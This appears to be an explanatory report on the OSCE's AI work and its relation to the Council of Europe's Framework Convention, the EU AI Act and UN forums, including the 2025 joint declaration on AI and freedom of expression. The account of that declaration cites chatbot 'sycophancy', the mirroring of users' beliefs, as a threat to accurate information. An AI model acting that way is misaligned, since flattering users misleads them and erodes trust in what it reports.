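# How the OSCE works with the Council of Europe, the United Nations and the European Union on artificial intelligence

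## The OSCE bodies that work on AI, and the institutions around them

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is a security organisation of 57 countries in Europe, Central Asia and North America, based in Vienna. It grew out of the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 governments from both sides of the Cold War signed in 1975, and it took its present name in 1995. Its work includes arms control, border management, election observation and media freedom. In recent years, several of its bodies have also taken up artificial intelligence (AI). They have no AI law or treaty of their own to apply, while the Council of Europe, the European Union and the United Nations already have rules or forums on AI.

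The 57 countries are called participating States rather than members because the OSCE has no founding treaty. The governments that signed the Final Act specified in it that nobody could register it as a treaty with the United Nations. The commitments adopted since are politically binding, which means that governments have promised to keep them but no court can enforce them as it would a treaty. A state that breaks one can expect questions from the others in the Permanent Council, the regular meeting of ambassadors in Vienna, and perhaps a critical report. In Moscow in 1991 the states agreed that human rights commitments are "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating States", so a government cannot properly reply that the matter is internal.

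OSCE decisions need consensus, which the organisation's rules define as the absence of any objection, so any one of the 57 participating states can block a decision. This applies to new commitments, the budget, the choice of the country that chairs the organisation each year, and the appointment of senior officials. There is a narrow exception for gross violations of OSCE commitments, which the other states used to suspend Yugoslavia in 1992.

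The OSCE also defines security broadly, with three "dimensions": military and political, economic and environmental, and human. The human dimension covers human rights and democracy, on the reasoning that a state which abuses its own people is a less safe neighbour. Britain and other states restated this reasoning in December 2026 in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Human rights and fundamental freedoms* (2026), calling respect for rights a prerequisite for lasting peace "among and within States". On this view, an algorithm that makes independent news hard to find is a security issue, much like a cyberattack.

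### What each body may do

The OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media (the Representative) is an independent office in Vienna that the participating States created in 1997. Jan Braathu has held it since December 2024. The Representative monitors media developments in all 57 participating States and gives early warning of problems. When a government seriously breaches its commitments on free expression, the Representative raises the matter directly with that government and reports to the Permanent Council. The mandate excludes any judicial role. It also predates the present AI industry, so the office addresses AI through its effects on the media, such as when platforms use AI to rank or remove what people publish. The Representative can issue guidance on such questions or sign a joint declaration with counterparts elsewhere, as it did on AI in October 2025, without first asking the participating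 States to approve the text.

The OSCE Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), in Warsaw, is best known for observing elections. It also reviews draft laws when states ask, trains officials and publishes handbooks. On AI, it has chosen to focus on freedom of thought, a right with far less case law than freedom of expression. ODIHR's *Human rights and new technologies* warns that these technologies can influence how people think, limit their choices and "even intrude into private thoughts". The office asks for clear safeguards, human oversight and open public debate, and offers guidance and education to policymakers and developers.

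The choice makes legal sense because international law lets governments restrict speech on certain grounds but treats the freedom to hold a thought as absolute. ODIHR also needs no new commitment to rely on this freedom, since the Final Act names freedom of thought in the heading of its seventh principle. An absolute right cannot be balanced against other interests, so its reach depends on what counts as interference. That is hard to define, because newspapers and advertisers shape opinion too. The OSCE publication *Think Again: Freedom of Thought in the Age of AI* asks states for safeguards grounded in human rights. According to Digital Watch's *OSCE warns AI threatens freedom of thought*, Ahmed Shaheed of the University of Essex, a former UN expert on freedom of religion or belief, urged states at a Warsaw conference to work with ODIHR so that AI development respects personal autonomy and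 dignity.

The OSCE Secretariat in Vienna serves the participating States. Its Transnational Threats Department helps them with counter-terrorism, cyber security, policing and borders. Its Conflict Prevention Centre handles early warning, and another office covers economic and environmental matters, including corruption. These departments train, advise and run projects. They can bring AI into that work, but they cannot set rules for governments.

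The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly brings together members of the 57 national parliaments. It adopts its declarations by majority vote, so it can take positions that the governments could not agree on, but for the same reason its texts do not bind any government. Bos reports in *OSCE Calls Artificial Intelligence Security Risk and Condemns ‘Russian Aggression’* that the Assembly expressed "deep concern" in its 2024 Bucharest Declaration that terrorist organisations might misuse AI. When it met in The Hague in July 2026, the Assembly offered only its "views to the OSCE Ministers" (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2026).

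### Onori's account of AI across the organisation

In September 2025 the Assembly appointed Federica Onori, an Italian parliamentarian, as its Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence. Her mandate is to examine what AI means for security, human rights and governance in the region, monitor developments, promote debate among parliamentarians, liaise with others working on AI policy and advise the Assembly's President. She has no authority over the Secretariat, the Representative or ODIHR, so she learns about their AI work by asking them. She spent two days in Vienna doing this in January 2026, and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence advances co-operation on AI governance* (2026) described the visit as "mapping AI-related activities across the OSCE ecosystem".

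Onori (2026) reported the results a month later in *Report of the OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence*. She found that OSCE programmes and operations already used AI, "albeit in a decentralised manner", in economic governance, anti-corruption work, support for counter-terrorism and law enforcement, early warning, media freedom, and the analysis of energy and climate data. The officials she met insisted on respecting existing human rights commitments and on keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks a system's output before anyone acts on it.

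This is the closest thing to an overview of the OSCE's AI work, but it is only two pages long and names no system, supplier, budget or internal rule. It also does not distinguish between OSCE staff using AI (an analyst sifting reports for signs of conflict, say) and OSCE staff advising governments about AI, which is more likely what media-freedom work involves. The difference matters in law enforcement, where helping a police force adopt an AI tool is a more serious step than holding a seminar on the subject, and Onori's list does not separate the two. She does not name ODIHR among the bodies she met, but she presents the list as a selection and may well have spoken to its staff.

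She described her own role cautiously, writing that parliamentarians could add value by making the institutions' expertise usable for parliaments and connecting debates that now run separately, "without duplicating the technical or operational work of OSCE executive structures". That commitment covers overlap within the OSCE, while for other organisations she spoke of co-operation and shared knowledge, naming the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide body of parliaments, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

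Onori also called for collaboration across human rights, security and democratic institutions at a parliamentary conference on AI in London (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *OSCE PA Special Representative Federica Onori calls for co-ordinated parliamentary oversight*, 2025). In *Intervention of the OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she told the Assembly's leadership that she had deliberately contributed to all three of its committees, one for each dimension, because AI is "not a niche issue". In May she spoke in Brussels on deepfakes and "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. *In Brussels, Special Representative Onori addresses UN-organized forum on AI governance* (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2026) describes the event as part of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly also lists a second report from her,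 dated July 2026.

### Whether the 57 have agreed anything on AI

The participating States appear to have no consensus commitment devoted to AI, with one possible exception from December 2026.

Their foreign ministers meet once a year as the Ministerial Council, where they usually make new commitments. The OSCE (2025) listed three texts adopted at the Vienna meeting in December 2025, none with AI in its title: a decision closing the Minsk Process (the OSCE's mediation between Armenia and Azerbaijan), a decision on the time and place of the next meeting, and a final document.

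The possible exception comes from the next meeting, in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026. Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026) listed an agreement on foreseeing the security implications of emerging technologies among those reached there. The Swiss news site did not report whether all 57 participating states adopted it as a formal commitment, or whether it mentions AI. If both are true, it would be the OSCE's first commitment of that kind. Even then, an agreement to anticipate what a technology may do would fall short of setting rules for how governments may use it.

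Such a text would fit the programme of Switzerland, which chaired the OSCE in 2026. Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* lists AI governance among the Swiss priorities, under the heading of technological sovereignty. In September the OSCE (2026) opened its yearly Economic and Environmental Forum in Prague with a programme on anticipating technologies and on "science diplomacy", the use of scientific co-operation to ease relations between states. Later that month Switzerland held a conference in Zug on keeping cyber incidents from becoming international crises, and the OSCE (2026) presented stronger dialogue as the way to do this. Such meetings can prepare for a commitment but do not create one.

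The OSCE's 57 participating States, including Russia and the United States, have agreed on technology before. In 2013 and 2016 the Permanent Council adopted a total of 16 voluntary measures to lower the risk of conflict over cyber incidents, such as naming contact points and exchanging national views. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, however, Moscow has blocked numerous decisions, as Vindobona reported, and it particularly dislikes the OSCE's election monitoring and human rights work. A commitment on AI and human rights would have to overcome that opposition.

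In 2026 the states adopted an annual budget, their first in five years, and on 27 November they reached consensus on the next one, the OSCE (2026) announced. They could not agree on who should chair the organisation in 2027. Six countries had offered to do so, according to Corriere del Ticino's *L'OSCE saluta Lugano senza presidenza, «in gioco c'è tutto»* (2026), and Switzerland had proposed settling the chair for several years at once. The Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel warned that without a chair there would be "no more Permanent Council, no more decisions and no more dialogue", as quoted in Ziegler's *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (2026). Talks were to continue in Vienna the following week.

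The OSCE could not adopt any new commitment on AI while its chair was vacant. A vacancy would probably do less damage to the guidance, since the Representative and ODIHR work under standing mandates and the states have already agreed the funding for 2027. However, the two bodies are not fully independent, because their heads cannot take office without consensus among the states. In 2020 the Representative's post was empty from July to December because the states could not agree on a renewal.

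### The other institutions, and the eleven states outside the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, in Strasbourg, is a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and includes the European Court of Human Rights. UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The UN only recently took up AI governance as a standing subject. In August 2025 its General Assembly approved the terms for an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The EU called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject, in a statement from its diplomatic service, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

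| Institution | Membership | Main AI instrument | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | 57 participating States | No known AI commitment by all 57 (the status of the Lugano technology text is unclear); guidance from its bodies | Commitments are politically binding; guidance is advisory |
| Council of Europe | 46 states, all of them in the OSCE | Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (2024) | Treaty, legally binding on those that ratify it |
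| European Union | 27 states, all of them in the OSCE | AI Act (2024) | Directly binding law in the member states |
| UNESCO | 194 states, 55 of them in the OSCE | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) | Non-binding |
| United Nations | 193 states, 56 of them in the OSCE | General Assembly resolution on the scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Creates two forums; puts no binding AI rules on states |

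Every member of the Council of Europe and of the EU is also in the OSCE. Eleven OSCE states belong to neither: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, the United States, Canada, Mongolia and the Holy See. The case for separate OSCE work on AI rests largely on these eleven, because the Council of Europe offers the other 46 a stronger instrument, and the EU offers 27 of those an even stronger one.

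The case is stronger for some of these countries than for others. The Framework Convention is open to countries outside the Council of Europe, so the gap for the United States and Canada is smaller than it looks from membership alone. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, but Russia still sits in the OSCE, where other governments can question it in person and where it can veto whatever they propose. US support for the OSCE has become doubtful. Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna* reports that at the December 2025 meeting the United States threatened to reconsider its participation unless the OSCE made "genuine and immediate reforms". The State Department official Brendan Hanrahan asked for a budget cut of at least €15 million by December 2026 and complained of "ideological projects".

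The argument is strongest for Central Asia and Mongolia. The AI Act is not law in these six countries, and the European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over them. They belong to the UN and UNESCO, and the UN has its own expert on freedom of expression who writes to governments, but that expert covers the whole world. The Representative covers 57 countries and can hold each of these six governments to the commitments on free expression it accepted when it joined the OSCE.

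## The 2025 joint declaration on AI and freedom of expression

On 24 October 2025, four officials who defend freedom of expression for different international organisations adopted a joint text on AI, which the OSCE published as *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They were the Representative, Jan Braathu, and three special rapporteurs, one from the UN, one from the Organization of American States (OAS) and one from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom these bodies appoint to monitor a particular right or country. The four officials call themselves "mandate holders". No government had to approve their text, so they could go much further than the 57 participating States have gone together.

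### How the four came to write about AI

The first joint declaration dates from November 1999, when only the UN, the OSCE and the OAS had such officials. Their African counterpart joined in 2006. They have produced one declaration for every year since 1999, and they opened the 2025 text by reaffirming all 26 earlier ones. The titles in the OSCE's *Joint declarations* collection reflect changes in how people get their news, with the internet appearing in 2011, "fake news" in 2017 and elections in the digital age in 2020. The 2025 declaration is the first with AI in its title, but earlier ones touched on the subject. In 2019 the mandate holders asked for responses to deepfakes that respect human rights, and in 2020 they asked platforms to make sure that algorithmic ranking did not hide election news.

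The declaration's immediate forerunner was a short statement the four made on 7 May 2025 at a World Press Freedom Day conference in Brussels. In the OSCE's *Joint statement on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2025), they promised guidance on AI, but each also spoke separately about rather different concerns. Pedro Vaca of the OAS complained that human rights specialists come into AI development too late, and wanted freedom of expression built in from the start. Braathu said that newsrooms depend on platforms, while AI developers train their systems on journalism without permission, credit or payment. Geereesha Topsy Sonoo, the African rapporteur, pointed out that Africa lacks the chips, data centres, research capacity and finance to build its own large models, which leaves Africans with tools that work poorly in their languages and for their skin tones. Irene Khan, the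 UN rapporteur, wanted people to judge AI by the quality of the news and the trust it restores, rather than by speed or profit.

Much of this reappears in the October declaration. Vaca's point became a demand for checks at every stage of an AI system's life, Braathu's became a demand for consent and compensation, and Sonoo's became a call for states to fund models that serve neglected languages.

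The mandate holders also held a public consultation. Contributions included *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2025) by Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group. According to the OSCE's *Healthy Online Information Spaces Conference Report* (2026), guests at the Representative's conference in Vienna saw a preview of the declaration two days before its formal launch at the World Congress of the International Press Institute (IPI), a network of journalists. IPI's *Launch of the Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Freedom of Expression* lists Vaca, Sonoo and Braathu as speakers, with a moderator from ARTICLE 19, the free-speech organisation that helped bring the mandate holders together in 1999. The UN rapporteur is not listed, although the UN mandate is one of the four behind the declaration.

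### What is in the text

The mandate holders begin with four areas in which AI affects free expression and describe benefits and risks in each. On access to information, they recognise that AI search, translation and speech-to-text help people find and use reliable material. But recommender systems also determine what people come across, in ways that are largely hidden, and may favour engaging content over accurate content. The officials list "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to mirror its user's beliefs, among the threats to accurate information.

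On freedom of expression, AI can help minorities reach an audience and help platforms find incitement or abuse. It can also remove lawful posts by mistake, and people use deepfakes to drive women out of public life. The main worry about freedom of opinion is personalised persuasion, in which a system learns a person's habits and steers what they see over time.

The fourth area is the media. Journalists use AI for transcription, fact-checking and data analysis, while AI companies train their models on journalists' work and readers increasingly get that work through AI companies instead of directly. The declaration contains no figures on this. When Braathu presented it to the participating States a month later, in the OSCE's *Regular Report to the Permanent Council* (2025), he cited research co-ordinated by the European Broadcasting Union in which 45 percent of about 3,000 answers from AI assistants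 about the news contained significant errors of fact or sourcing. A licence fee would not fix inaccurate summaries, which are a separate problem from the unpaid use of journalists' work.

The declaration then sets out seven principles: freedom of opinion and expression, a pluralistic information environment, privacy, equality, equitable access to AI, transparency with effective remedies, and international co-operation. They are general enough that few governments would object to them in public. The recommendations are more specific, and the mandate holders address them to many audiences.

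| Addressee | Main requests |
|---|---|
| States, in their own use of AI | Keep AI out of war propaganda, disinformation and the surveillance of journalists; make human rights due diligence a condition of public contracts |
| States, as regulators | Require due diligence and transparency from companies; create strong oversight bodies; address concentrated market power |
| International organisations | Build freedom of opinion and expression into their AI frameworks |
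| AI companies | Publish their due diligence; explain automated moderation and let users appeal; withhold surveillance technology where there is a significant risk of abuse |
| Investors and financial institutions | Examine AI projects before funding them; refuse those without adequate safeguards |
| Technology suppliers to the media | Respect editorial independence; give newsrooms ample warning of changes to systems they depend on |
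| Civil society | Hold governments and companies to account; help people whom AI has harmed |
| Journalists and media organisations | Make a named person accountable for AI; assess the risks before using it |

### The most demanding points

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty in this field, a government may restrict speech if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. The right to hold opinions, like the freedom of thought on which ODIHR works, is absolute. The mandate holders apply this protection to AI, writing that a system that undermines "human autonomy or creativity" intrudes unacceptably on the right to form opinions free from "non-consensual interference and manipulation".

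Taken literally, this principle is very broad. A writing assistant that made its users less creative would violate an absolute right. The word "non-consensual" narrows the principle a little, but many people accept consent notices without reading them, and the mandate holders do not say where persuasion becomes manipulation. ODIHR has the same difficulty with freedom of thought. Perhaps for this reason, the recommendations are milder than the principle. They call on states to limit "pervasive tracking and targeting" through data protection law, and to make companies assess the risk to people who are especially susceptible to manipulation. They do not include a ban on micro-targeting, which is the use of data about individuals to tailor messages to them.

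That assessment is part of human rights due diligence, which means checking in advance and continuously whether an activity harms people's rights, and acting on the findings. The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should communicate how they deal with their effects on human rights, and independent verification can make that reporting more credible. The mandate holders go further and want states to make due diligence compulsory at every stage of an AI system's life, and to subject it to "external, independent and transparent scrutiny". They also want companies to publish the assessments. But they set no threshold of size or risk, so a two-person start-up would appear to face the same duty as a large laboratory. They also do not discuss what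 happens when an assessment contains trade secrets or describes a weakness that attackers could exploit.

The mandate holders want data protection, copyright and similar rules to ensure that the extraction of training data is based, among other things, on "consent and compensation". They apply this to journalism in particular, including AI summaries that answer readers' questions without sending them to the news site. This is stricter than the law in much of the OSCE region. For instance, a 2019 EU directive lets developers mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rights holder opts out, whereas a consent requirement would mean asking first.

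The argument for payment is that reporting costs money, and a publisher that loses its readers to a summary may not be able to produce the next report. But payment may conflict with another of the officials' aims. They describe the concentration of corporate power in AI as a "substantial risk to pluralism" and ask states to guarantee a competitive field. If every developer must buy licences, the largest companies can afford them most easily, and a university team building a model for a minority language may not be able to. The officials propose public funding for such models, which would help if governments provided it. They do not say whether states should reduce concentration by blocking mergers, opening up infrastructure or some other means.

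Texts on free speech seldom address investors, but the mandate holders ask banks and funds to do their own due diligence before financing AI, and not to fund projects that lack "adequate human rights safeguards" or have links to systematic violations. This could be effective, since developing large models takes a lot of capital and a lender can set conditions before a product exists. But the mandate holders do not define "adequate", and without a common standard each investor would decide for itself what to require.

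### Why it names no AI treaty or law

The mandate holders rely on international human rights law in general and on the Guiding Principles. They do not name the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the EU's AI Act or the UNESCO Recommendation, although all three existed by 2024. They refer to such instruments only indirectly, by asking international organisations to build free expression into the "frameworks, best practices and policies" they adopt for AI. The declaration's audience therefore includes the Council of Europe and the EU.

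The mandate holders do not explain the omission. The obvious reason is that they address a worldwide audience, and a government in Africa or Latin America has little reason to follow an EU regulation. The Covenant, by contrast, binds more than 170 states, including every OSCE participating State except the Holy See, so it covers ten of the eleven OSCE states outside the Council of Europe.

This is a better explanation for leaving out the AI Act than for the other omissions. UNESCO's membership is as wide as the UN's, and the Framework Convention is open to countries outside Europe. Governments from several continents had already welcomed the convention in the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), so a global text could have mentioned it without seeming too focused on Europe. The officials may have acted partly out of habit, since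 the preamble refers to earlier declarations in the series. They may also have preferred not to endorse instruments with weaker demands on companies than their own.

Hostility was probably not the reason, at least for Braathu. In the same November report to the participating States, he called full implementation of the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act across the member states "critical". He was speaking only for himself there, whereas a joint text also had to suit three colleagues whose regions have no such laws.

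Individual office-holders with a specific mandate for freedom of expression signed the declaration, rather than the UN or the OSCE as organisations. The Council of Europe and the EU have no equivalent office, so neither has a signatory. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights covers all rights, and its committees consist largely of government representatives. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a similarly broad remit. The OSCE Representative in effect represents Europe in this series of declarations, while most of Asia has no regional official of this kind.

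### Legal weight

The *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* is not binding, and none of the governments of the OSCE's 57 participating States agreed to it. The OSCE's page for the declaration carries a disclaimer that the views in it are "not given nor necessarily endorsed" by the organisation unless it is explicitly the author.

A government finds it harder to disown a promise it has made than advice from four experts, and Braathu's own practice reflects this. He told the participating States that the declarations contain "standard-setting recommendations", but in the same speech he relied far more heavily on a decision about the safety of journalists that all 57 adopted in Milan in 2018. The UK government's *Report by the Representative on Freedom of the Media* (2026), a response to his next report from 15 states that support him, reminds the other states of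 the Milan decision and does not mention the declaration on AI.

Waiting for all 57 participating States to agree would probably have produced no declaration. In 2023 only 45 of them joined a statement on the safety of women journalists, although it repeated calls that all 57 had accepted in Milan. Consensus on payment for training data, or on what investors owe the public, is much less likely. Braathu could sign without consensus because the Representative's office is autonomous. The EU defended that autonomy in EEAS's *OSCE Permanent Council No. 1561*, calling the office "the world's only intergovernmental media freedom watchdog".

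Earlier declarations have had some influence beyond the offices that wrote them. In *Youth Initiative for Human Rights v. Serbia* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights cited a 2004 joint declaration on access to information among the relevant international texts. The case concerned an intelligence agency that refused to tell a non-governmental organisation how many people it had put under surveillance. The court based its finding of a violation on the European Convention on Human Rights, which Serbia had ratified, not on the declaration. In the early years, the UN rapporteurs annexed the declarations to their reports to the UN Commission on Human Rights, which put them on record as UN documents but did not make them decisions by states.

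The 2025 text is therefore likely to have the most influence where it interprets law that states have already accepted. A court could cite it to support the view that covert manipulation interferes with freedom of opinion, because the Covenant already protects that freedom. The passages on investors, market power and compensation have much less basis in treaty law, and their effect will depend on whether legislators find them persuasive.

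### Use since October 2025

Most recorded uses of the declaration so far are by the mandate holders themselves. Braathu presented it to the Permanent Council in November 2025 as a complement to his office's policy manual on technology companies, which appeared the same month as the declaration. Apart from the mandate holders, Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Joint UN, OSCE, OAS, ACHPR Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression* (2025) lists the declaration as teaching material. The EU praised the manual in its April 2026 statement but did not mention the declaration. AI was again a theme of Braathu's November 2026 report, but the OSCE's summary (2026) does not mention the declaration. No court appears to have cited the declaration yet.

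A year is a short time for a joint declaration, which can still be used several years after its adoption. In *Regular Report to the Permanent Council*, Braathu (2026) listed insults that public officials had recently used against journalists, including "traitor" and "enemy of the state", and measured such language against the Milan decision and the 2021 joint declaration, which was by then more than four years old.

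The most substantial follow-up is the next declaration in the series, the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* (2026), which the mandate holders adopted on 4 May 2026. It concerns children, reaffirms the October text and includes a section on AI. The mandate holders warned that children who rely on chatbots for advice and companionship may form distorted views of relationships and reality, and they asked companies to build tools that encourage critical thinking. They were blunter than they had been about AI and adults' opinions when they said that states "must prohibit" AI tools from creating sexualised images of children, and they added that states should treat violations as crimes where appropriate.

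## The OSCE in the Council of Europe's AI treaty work

The mandate holders' declaration does not name the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, although the OSCE had a seat in the committee that negotiated it. The convention will be the first AI treaty to bind the states that ratify it. All 46 Council of Europe members could vote in the committee, but the OSCE could not. It also cannot join the treaty, which is open only to states and the EU. OSCE staff could influence the text only by persuading governments, and the Council of Europe has not published the records that would show whether they tried.

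### Three committees since 2019

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents its member governments, set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The options in the CAHAI's December 2020 report included a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets broad principles and leaves states to decide how to apply them. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) says the CAHAI thought it too early for detailed obligations, expected more governments to accept a looser text, and worried that rigid rules might hold back innovation.

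The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) then negotiated the treaty in ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The CAI spent the rest of its mandate on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In January 2026 the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over from the CAI.

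| Committee | Years | Main task | Place of the OSCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAHAI | 2019–2021 | Study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible | Unclear; the committee consulted widely |
| CAI | 2022–2025 | Negotiate the Framework Convention; draft HUDERIA | Participant, alongside the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| CDNET | From 2026 | Promote ratification; develop HUDERIA further | Participant without a vote, at its own expense |

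The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists the OSCE among the organisations that took part, but the positions the OSCE's representatives argued for are not public. The CAI did some of its drafting in closed sessions. In February 2023 its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, called recent leaks of documents and delegations' positions unacceptable. In April 2025 the secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory papers she had requested were not open to the public. The Council of Europe normally keeps such papers closed. In the 1960s it rejected a proposal to publish its negotiating papers and chose to issue explanatory reports on its treaties instead.

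The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) gives each member state one vote in CDNET. The OSCE may send representatives, but they cannot vote and the Council of Europe does not pay their costs. UNESCO, the OECD, the African Union and the EU attend on the same terms. The EU still has considerable influence because its 27 member states hold more than half of the votes and often act together, whereas the OSCE has no common position on AI for its states to defend.

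### One adviser, online

CDNET first met in Strasbourg from 15 to 17 April 2026. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) lists one person from the OSCE, Julia Haas, an adviser to the Representative, who attended online. The OECD also sent one person online, so a presence this small was not unusual. But nobody attended from ODIHR or from the Secretariat departments that work on terrorism, policing and borders. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly was also absent, while the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had two staff members online.

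The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records no contribution from Haas, but she may well have spoken, since the report is a short summary that names few speakers.

The United States, Canada, the Holy See and Kazakhstan also took part, so 50 of the OSCE's 57 participating States have a place in CDNET. The other seven are Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Mongolia. Haas's office has a mandate covering all seven, although she did not speak for their governments. No other regional organisation at the meeting had such a mandate.

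The OSCE has no part in CDNET's main practical work, which is on HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks of AI systems. Seven of the committee's eleven assignments for 2026 and 2027 concern it. A public body that uses HUDERIA looks at the setting in which it wants to use an AI system, consults the people the system may affect, assesses how likely and how serious the harm could be, and plans how to prevent it. CDNET is now adding guidance on matters such as public procurement. By June 2027 it must also co-ordinate with the OECD's AI Observatory to set up an online platform where users can share their experience. The OECD is also helping to prepare HUDERIA training for the health sector.

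The mandate gives the OSCE no such task. It also leaves the OSCE off its list of outside forums where CDNET should promote the Council of Europe's standards, which includes the UN's Global Dialogue and the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers. The OECD is an obvious partner for a platform because its observatory already collects AI policies from many countries, and the OSCE runs nothing similar. Onori found that the OSCE uses AI in its early warning and its support for law enforcement, and the OSCE could still apply HUDERIA to those tools without anyone's permission.

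### What the treaty requires

Parties to the Framework Convention must ensure that activities involving AI systems, from design to decommissioning, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their national measures must reflect principles that include human dignity, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability. They must provide effective remedies for people when the use of an AI system violates their rights, and enough information for people to contest decisions made with it. Parties must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they regard as incompatible with human rights.

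The precautions should match the severity and probability of harm. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes in advance, whereas the convention leaves that judgement to each party. Stoyanova argues that the convention's more abstract approach does not necessarily weaken the obligations. But she also finds, from the drafts the CAI released, that the negotiators lowered the level of protection during the talks.

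The drafts of June 2022 and early 2023 applied to both public bodies and private companies. They also gave individuals rights, including the rights to see the relevant records, have a human review a decision, and know that they were dealing with an AI system. In July 2023 the CAI removed the direct rules for companies and most of these rights. In the final text, governments need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with a machine. Civil society groups blamed the weaker safeguards on the involvement of non-members such as the United States. Stoyanova reports this criticism but points out that, because the talks were secret, any one state's influence is hard to document.

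The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor running a benefits system for a ministry. For all other companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks, and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act.

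The two options may differ less than they seem to. According to the explanatory report, a state does not necessarily need new legislation and may rely on administrative or even voluntary measures. The mandate holders want states to make human rights due diligence compulsory for companies, so a government could comply with the Framework Convention and still fall well short of the joint declaration.

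### The exemption for national security

Article 3 of the convention lets a party exempt AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

The treaty's explanatory report confirms that the treaty covers the prevention, investigation and prosecution of crime as long as national security is not at stake. It therefore covers a city police force that uses facial recognition to find burglars, but may not cover an intelligence service that uses the same software to follow suspected spies. Counter-terrorism could count as either ordinary policing or national security, and in practice the government concerned will make the first decision.

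The OSCE works both in areas the treaty covers, such as policing, and in areas it leaves out, such as arms control. In the 1994 Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security, its participating States committed themselves to democratic political control of their armed forces, intelligence services and police. This commitment extends to institutions that the treaty leaves out. It is politically binding on all 57 States and has no exemption for national security.

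This may be the best argument for OSCE work on AI that the Council of Europe could not easily do itself. An intelligence service that uses an algorithm to select people for surveillance raises an obvious question about democratic control. But the OSCE has not yet developed the point. Its 57 participating States have not agreed on how the Code applies to AI, and the only OSCE official at CDNET's first meeting came from the office for media freedom.

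### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention is not yet in force. It enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chişinău, Moldova.

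By late October 2026 the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Some websites have reported otherwise. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway as having ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed separately because the EU signed on behalf of its members.

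The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. No EU country has signed in its own name, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed. Moldova, Canada and Israel told CDNET in April that they were trying to speed up their ratifications. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect before April 2027.

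Of the eleven OSCE states outside the Council of Europe, only the United States and Canada have signed the convention. The Holy See could also sign because it took part in the negotiations. The other eight, including Mongolia and all the Central Asian states, did not take part, so they cannot join until the convention is in force and every party has agreed to invite them.

### The Co-ordination Group and the Chişinău meeting

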